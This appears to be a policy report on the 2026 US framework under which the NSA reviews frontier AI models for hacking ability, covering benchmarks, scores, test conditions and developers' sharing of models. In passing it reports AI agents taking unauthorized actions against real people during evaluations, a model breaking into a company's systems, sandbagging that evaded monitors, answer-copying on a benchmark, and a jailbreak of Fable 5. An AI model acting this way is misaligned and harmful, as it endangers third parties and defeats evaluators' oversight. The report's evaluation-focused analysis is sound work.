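If Moonshot's next open-weight model proved far better at hacking than its last one, that jump could justify a review. But the framework would not cover the model, both because it is open-weight and because its developer is Chinese. Extending the framework to open-weight models would still leave it out, and a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA before release.

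American officials could download the model and test it without Moonshot's permission. But this would not give them the head start that the review is supposed to provide, because foreign spies and criminals could download the model on the same day.

### Has the framework changed since August?

The administration has not published the framework, despite several attempts to obtain it. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed the next day that it was still unreleased.

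Protect Democracy's lawsuit led the White House science office to release 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The group had requested the text of the framework and the terms of participation under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

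The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents about the framework. The Information reported the refusal at the start of November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have not announced any revisions to the framework since August.

The review is easy to confuse with other voluntary arrangements that were added later. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. The companies monitor their own models and pay outsiders to check them, whereas under the August framework government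 officials examine the models. The accord also includes Meta and xAI, whose models might not count as state of the art under the framework.

To carry out the accord, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

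The next chance for a change may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

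## What do the tests measure?

The NSA needs to test how well frontier models can hack and whether they are safe and reliable enough to run on classified networks. A high hacking score doesn't rule a model out for government work and may be why the agency wants it.

### Tests for classified networks

The NSA was working on classified use of AI models before Trump signed either directive. In May 2026, NSA director General Joshua Rudd announced a joint task force with Cyber Command in an internal email. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarizes a Politico report, the task force is to assess how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on "high-side" systems, the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security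 Center, which the agency now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center.

Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* quotes a broader question from the same Politico report, about how to "safely deploy leading AI models" in every part of the Pentagon's work, which includes attacking foreign networks. The task force could therefore consider a model unsuitable if it refuses to help with hacking, although its refusals would reassure anyone worried about criminals using it.

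Neither account describes the tests. The best public clue is guidance on evaluating models that the NSA (2026) published on 20 October with NIST, CISA and others. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data to the wrong system or exploiting a flaw to gain unauthorized access. Any of these would be especially serious on a classified network, so a test for classified use has to check what a model does outside its task as well as how well it does the task.

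Officials would also have to repeat such checks for every model they install. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command was building infrastructure to switch between models from any vendor. He wanted it to be ready even if operators asked for "an open-source made-in-China model".

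### How do evaluators test hacking ability?

The NSA's benchmark is secret, so outsiders do not know which tasks it contains, how many attempts a model gets or what score makes it a covered model. But other evaluators have published much about their tests, which shows what such a benchmark can measure.

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, CAISI, is the Commerce Department's civilian body for testing AI models. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, though Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports in June that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

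In the simplest test, an evaluator asks a model knowledge questions about computer security and marks the answers. This is quick and cheap, but a model that explains an attack well may still be unable to carry one out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has moved from probing them in a chat to harder, practical tests.

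In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a small computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a narrow skill, and a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines.

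Evaluators test those longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The institute's range "The Last Ones" represents a small company with weak defenses. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators record whether a model finishes and how far it gets, so they can compare models that fail. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

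The hardest tests to build and interpret use real products. Irregular, a testing company that works closely with AI developers, describes its FrontierCyber suite of such tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model gets a security objective for current software or hardware, with no planted weakness or prepared route. The evaluators may not know of a solution themselves, so a failure could mean the model is weak or the product is secure, but a success is much easier to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

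Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The difference can also matter in politics. Senator Mark Warner, citing Rudd, told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Finley (2026) reported a more modest account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

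### What did models score in 2026?

The July results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The newest results, from 1 December, are in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | Evaluator | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 32%; GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, 24% |
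| The Last Ones | Take over a weakly defended network | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 in 1 of 10 attempts; the two best US models in 6 and 7 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real products with no planted weakness | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra 86 of 226 challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol 34 |
| Zero Energy | Take over a better-defended network with no planted route | AI Security Institute | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

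The most striking result came from Zero Energy, a range that the institute built with the security company SpecterOps and that follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so a perfect score does not prove that a model never fails. But no model had shown this level of ability on the institute's ranges before.

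Irregular's results are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This finding is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because a company network can follow good practice and still be easier to break into than the best-protected individual products.

The FrontierCyber scores also show that people have trouble predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges and 17% of the "Hard" ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges and 39% of the "Hard" ones. A threshold such as "solves hard tasks" would therefore depend a lot on who labeled the tasks.

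CAISI avoids some of this by using the models' results to place them on a common scale. A gain of 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 9, a success rate of about 53%. The NSA could use a score on a similar scale as its threshold, though nobody has said that it does. Each estimate is limited by the quality of the tasks used to make it, and Kimi K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

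### Why does a threshold depend on the conditions of the test?

Suppose officials decide that a model is covered if it can take over a certain simulated network, and a new model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts. It will probably fail if it gets only one attempt. With ten attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and with 22, about a 90% chance. Whether the same model is covered therefore depends largely on how many attempts the rule allows.

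The two ways of counting can give very different results. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Which number matters more depends on the attacker. A criminal who can try many companies needs only one success, while a spy trying to enter one closely watched network may get a single chance, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

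The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", because it got stuck on particular sections. If a model fails for the same reason every time, extra attempts help much less than the formula suggests.

Luck can also strongly affect results when there are only a few attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on The Last Ones, which is the expected result for a true success rate of 10%. But a model with a true rate of 2% would get exactly one success in ten about 17% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 30% would do so about 12% of the time. Officials would need many more runs to place a model near the threshold with any confidence.

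Scores also depend on the computing budget. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institute allowed 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. Time limits can also lower scores. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A criminal gang could easily afford either amount. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded.

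A model's score also depends on its tools and on the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model without them "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen is a defense contractor and may benefit from the increased spending on AI attack and defense it calls for, but its technical point is sound because attackers will use whatever tools are available.

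But realistic tools make testing more dangerous. The institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute then paused its highest-risk evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Cutting off the internet entirely is safer but may lead evaluators to underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

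Safety refusals may affect scores the most. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% in its tests of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work. The more capable model could therefore get the lower score with refusals switched on. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on closed US models to measure their full ability. The institute did the same for Zero Energy, so it warned that the results do not reflect public use.

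Evaluators generally need the developer's help to switch off a closed model's safeguards, so the NSA has a reason to negotiate even over models already on sale. If it tested a model through an ordinary customer account, the results would reflect the model's refusals as well as its capabilities.

Developers have not found a simple way to set thresholds either. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that setting and evaluating them can be challenging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Applying that definition still requires judgment about what counts as "many" and "well-protected".

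### How can a score mislead?

A model may score low because the test is poor. If evaluators give vague instructions or use clumsy software, the model may fail at tasks it could do with more skilled evaluators. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents, with extra training and human expertise, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the claim, but officials who spent an afternoon on their instructions could easily miss what a determined team could get a model to do in a month.

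A high score can also be misleading. CAISI reviewed records from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the answer from the internet instead of solving the puzzle. Secrecy helps the NSA here, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen and nobody can post the solutions online.

Simulated networks tend to make attacks too easy. The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger protection but still no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The lack of defenders may matter more as models improve. In Irregular's small, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but it scored 52%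 on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Against a watchful security team, the newer model's advantage might be much smaller than it is on simulated networks.

Old tests stop being useful for comparing strong models once those models all do well on them. In July, the most capable models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. ExploitBench could still identify a weak model then, but it could not show whether a later model was better than Astra.

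The NSA's benchmark could age just as quickly. The institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Later models exceeded even that rate. At 4.7 months per doubling, ability would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the four months after the benchmark's 1 August deadline. Maintaining the benchmark, as the order requires, may be harder than developing it.

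A model might also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected by the company's monitors. This is not evidence that the model underperforms without being told to, and OpenAI judged it better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the result means evaluators cannot rely on reading the model's written reasoning to catch deliberate underperformance.

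An accurate result can go out of date when the developer changes the model. About a month after the first Mythos Preview results, the institute tested a newer version. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the improvement on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A developer could produce a similar change without retraining, by giving a reviewed model better tools after release.

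### What can officials do in 30 days?

The 30 days of early government access are enough to run existing tests. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November. The 12 runs would not have fitted into that time one after another, so it must have run several at once. UK AISI and CAISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, although they called it preliminary and used only a selection of tests. After only a few days of internal testing in August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

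Officials could not build a serious new test in the same period. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it. If a new model completes every task in the NSA's benchmark, the agency will learn that the model is above the threshold but not by how much, unless it already has harder tests ready.

The institute's pause after its August incident lasted until about the end of September. A similar pause at the NSA could use up all thirty days.

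## Which developers have shared their models, and how freely?

Kosiba did not say which developers had handed over models for testing, but company announcements and press reports partly answer the question. Anthropic and OpenAI both let US officials test major models before releasing them widely in 2026, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to allow such tests. But these accounts nearly always name CAISI as the agency running the tests. They mostly describe the NSA as a user of the models, which an agency can become through an ordinary purchase.

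The table lists the main cases in date order.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Recipient | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | CAISI | Testing |
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | NSA | Use |
| April | Google's Gemini | Pentagon | Use in classified work |
| Before 9 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 | US government and the UK's AI Security Institute | Testing of safeguards |
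| June and July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | CAISI | Testing |
| Announced 21 July | Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Use in a limited pilot |
| August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Federal customers | Use |
| September | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | Federal customers | Use |

### Anthropic's models before June

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations and withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. The company named only 12 of the recipients. On 19 April, Axios cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the NSA was also using the model. The agency did not respond to a request for comment, but later reports, including Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), also describe the NSA as a Mythos user.

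It was unclear at first what the NSA did with Mythos. Most other recipients were using it to search their own systems for flaws. That is the main purpose of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing the model with selected organizations.

Axios reported two days later that CISA was not on the list, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, described the agencies with access as a "patchwork" that included CAISI and the NSA. Access does not seem to have followed a policy. The NSA had the model and CISA didn't, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use.

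CAISI's access was more formal. Anthropic and OpenAI had been its testing partners since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that the center had renegotiated both agreements and added Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before a model's release. When Trump signed the June order four weeks later, these five developers already had voluntary testing agreements with the government, but the agreements were with a civilian body and had no classified threshold.

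### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

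Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the government's export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including some Americans at the NSA.

The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

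The company ran those tests in its own defense, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the older models could repeat them. The government's public explanation was much vaguer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterward that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Part of the disagreement was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act, and the industry had no common scale for judging severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least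 the first two. Officials could reasonably have weighed it differently, especially if they were less sure than Anthropic that nobody would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks.

The NSA lost only part of its access. One person told DiMolfetta that some analysts had received notice that they would lose Mythos 5, while another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. DiMolfetta also cites a post by The Economist's defense editor, who had heard from a US official that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos. Red teams attack their own side's networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. The official said their authority to use the model came through Glasswing. If so, some of the NSA's security work depended on a place in a vendor's invitation program, a much weaker position than having a contract and a copy of the model on government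 computers.

Talks to end the controls began quickly. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background, which reduced friction. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". There were around 100 of these, according to Nextgov. Estimates of Glasswing's size before the controls range from about 150 to about 200 organizations, so a third to a half were still waiting for access.

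Fable 5 was still off on 27 June, when Axios reported that other agencies had judged it safe to bring back but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved. This is probably the clearest reported case of the NSA having a say in whether a company could sell an AI model, and it came more than a month before officials showed companies the August framework. Axios did not say what the NSA based its judgment on. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the NSA must have either agreed or failed to prevent it.

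By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to pull the model.

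When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would send technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. The NSA could be one of these partners, but Anthropic did not name them.

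### Anthropic's models after June

The company's next public step with the government was to offer it a newer model as an ordinary product. In September, FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that the model was available on Anthropic's platform for government customers. A federal office's use of this finished product doesn't show whether officials tested the model beforehand.

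Anthropic kept the related Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the US government restricted that model to selected American organizations. The reason for the change is unclear, but it may have to do with the institute's July evaluations, in which Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

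Organizations that want the less restricted version of the November models apply to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs those doing security or biomedical work to the company's own verification programs. In June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to organizations that the government had approved.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before the model's first release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this cooperation began before Anthropic withdrew its models.

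But the terms became stricter than OpenAI had expected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not foresee officials approving each customer. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes these companies more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The two descriptions may refer to the same procedure. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI gave officials names and received feedback. How voluntary that was depends on whether OpenAI could have ignored the feedback.

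OpenAI had judged that Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. The government asked for a limited release anyway. Its classified benchmark was not due until August, so the two sides had no agreed threshold for deciding whether the limits were necessary.

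CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official objected to that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about six weeks after first showing it to officials.

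Under the June order, officials examine a model before trusted partners receive it, but selected customers were already using GPT-5.6 while CAISI was still testing it.

DiMolfetta reported that federal customers could buy GPT-5.6 in August through OpenAI's enterprise service, which has the government's standard security authorization for cloud products. Agencies could therefore use the model without negotiating special access. None of these accounts mentions the NSA testing it before release.

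### Google and Meta

Google's clearest deal with the defense agencies is also about using its models. In April, Sabin cited a report that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified operations. More than 560 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive not to allow such work.

The evidence of early access for testing is weaker. Forlini wrote that Google said on 21 July it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), Google's announcement that day, says only that governments and trusted partners would get the model "soon", in a limited pilot. It describes Google's own tests but none by the government. Google may have told reporters more than it published, or Forlini may have understood the pilot as early access. The announcement is evidence that Google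 planned to supply the model to governments, not that officials had tested it.

The model is small and cheap, but it would be a sensible candidate for testing. Google's security staff used it to find serious flaws in the company's own services within two hours, and the model then wrote an attack that worked every time.

Meta was under public pressure in June to join the others. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was calling on the company to submit its models for review. The quotation in the title suggests that an agreement was close. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) later reported that the companies at the 4 August meeting, including Meta, had agreed to the August framework. Meta also signed the joint commitment on audits in September. Neither the framework nor the commitment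 is the testing agreement that officials wanted in June, so they do not establish whether Meta ever signed that agreement.

Meta let a private company, Irregular, test its models. In the week of the August meeting, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, after a mistake in Irregular's setup gave the model internet access. Meta can learn about a model's dangers from Irregular's tests, but they do not let the NSA or CAISI examine the model.

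### Is the sharing voluntary?

The administration's case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The June order rules out using its review as a license, and the White House official who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The June controls on Anthropic relied on a separate export authority and followed a specific report about a model already on the market. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, so officials were not punishing it for refusing a test.

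Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers may find dangers that a company has missed, and a predictable process is better for business than a sudden ban. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to set up a regular process. Anthropic also supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and fair.

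Critics reply that the order's wording matters little if the government can hurt a company in other ways. Anthropic lost its best public model for 18 days, only weeks after filing confidentially to go public, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Customers' automated work stopped partway through, and some companies switched to competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A rival that saw this would have good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit a release, even without a threat.

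Several policy experts say the result amounts to licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system "informal" licensing without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint about the August framework. They are partly worried about favoritism. A company that loses out through private conversations with officials doesn't have the published criteria or right of appeal that normally come with a formal license.

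Government contracts add to the pressure. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on contract terms. A judge blocked parts of that action in March, but other developers could still see what might follow a disagreement. Customers may add pressure too, as Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear buyers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Developers of open-weight models can't easily solve this by volunteering, because the framework excludes their models.

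Ropes & Gray warns that participating companies risk exposing intellectual property during the 30 days, and that a foreign developer could face security objections at home if it gave a model to an American spy agency. Nolan thinks the framework's limits on "employees" may apply to the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company could lose the use of its best model for up to a month while officials examined it. Developers that accept such terms presumably expect to gain something or worry about what would happen if they refused.

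The June episode shows that the government can get a leading model taken off the market within hours without using the June order, and that earlier cooperation with testers does not protect a company. Anthropic promised more early access as part of the settlement, which somewhat supports the view that officials can use one power to obtain access that another document describes as voluntary. But Anthropic had been sharing models with the government for nearly two years and described some of its promises as a continuation of that work, so the controls can explain only part of what it offered.

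Anthropic had not declined a review, so the episode does not show that officials would use export controls against a developer that did. It also does not show that the controls would have survived a legal challenge, because the two sides ended them by negotiation.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence of pressure. OpenAI began sharing the model with officials before the controls on Anthropic, apparently by choice. Two weeks after the controls, it accepted customer-by-customer limits that it had not expected and said publicly that it disliked. It is therefore fair to call OpenAI's decision to show officials the model voluntary, but generous to call the release terms voluntary. The administration's position would have much stronger support if a developer had openly refused a review, released a highly capable model anyway and suffered no retaliation, but that did not happen in any of the cases here.

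## Why is the NSA in charge, and who can check its work?

Companies that let the US government test their models in 2026 usually named CAISI as the tester. But under the June order, the NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order therefore gives an intelligence agency with a secret benchmark a central role in work that a civilian body had been doing partly in public.

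### How is the work divided?

The NSA, the Treasury and CISA together build the classified benchmark and set the threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models are covered, by most commentators' reading. IAPS lists the officials who must be consulted at each stage.

| Body | Benchmark and threshold | Deciding whether a model is covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Builds jointly | Director decides |
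| Treasury | Builds jointly | No required part |
| CISA | Builds jointly | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| White House science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted | No required part |

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has more influence than the table suggests. His office led the early talks with industry and also handles the lists of trusted partners, according to records the government described in a lawsuit. The Commerce Department also has more power than it appears to. Its export bureau took Anthropic's models off the market in June, and CAISI, part of the department's NIST, holds the testing agreements with developers.

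The Treasury's role is harder to explain. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, helped revive the order after Trump cancelled the first signing, and banks are an obvious target for hackers. But the department is unlikely to overrule the NSA on how to measure hacking ability, so the NSA probably has more control over the benchmark than an equal three-way split would give it.

### How did the NSA get the central role?

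The Biden administration began the government's testing of models and based it on the work of AI safety institutes abroad, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. CAISI's agreements with developers cover risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview made officials reconsider. In late April, Cairncross's office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups about the dangers of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the office was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. News of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came the next day, so the administration was expanding civilian testing in the same week that it was considering a military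 alternative.

By 21 May the draft order already assigned the determination to the NSA's director. It isn't publicly known who proposed this. The NSA was a natural choice within the Defense Department once the plan focused on hacking, but that focus left out the biological and chemical risks that CAISI tests for.

### What happened to CAISI?

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public would see.

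Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. In the letter, which his office published, he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure. He asked officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". His main argument was that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in its models, and that outside researchers could build on those reports.

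Budd wrote that CAISI had reportedly been told to "cease" publishing, which sounds more permanent than a pause. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute did publish their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, which fits a pause better. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, and the administration has an obvious interest in publicizing weaknesses in Chinese models, so the assessment doesn't show that CAISI can publish as freely about American ones.

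CAISI has kept testing, examining GPT-5.6 during OpenAI's limited preview and Anthropic's new safeguards before the export controls ended. Its role in the new review is much less clear. In August the White House was still deciding how NIST and CISA would help evaluate models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), while Kratsios's office worked on testing standards. Officials have not announced the outcome.

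CAISI could give the government a second opinion by separately testing the same models as the NSA. If their results were very different, officials would know that at least one of the tests needed to be rechecked.

### The case for the NSA

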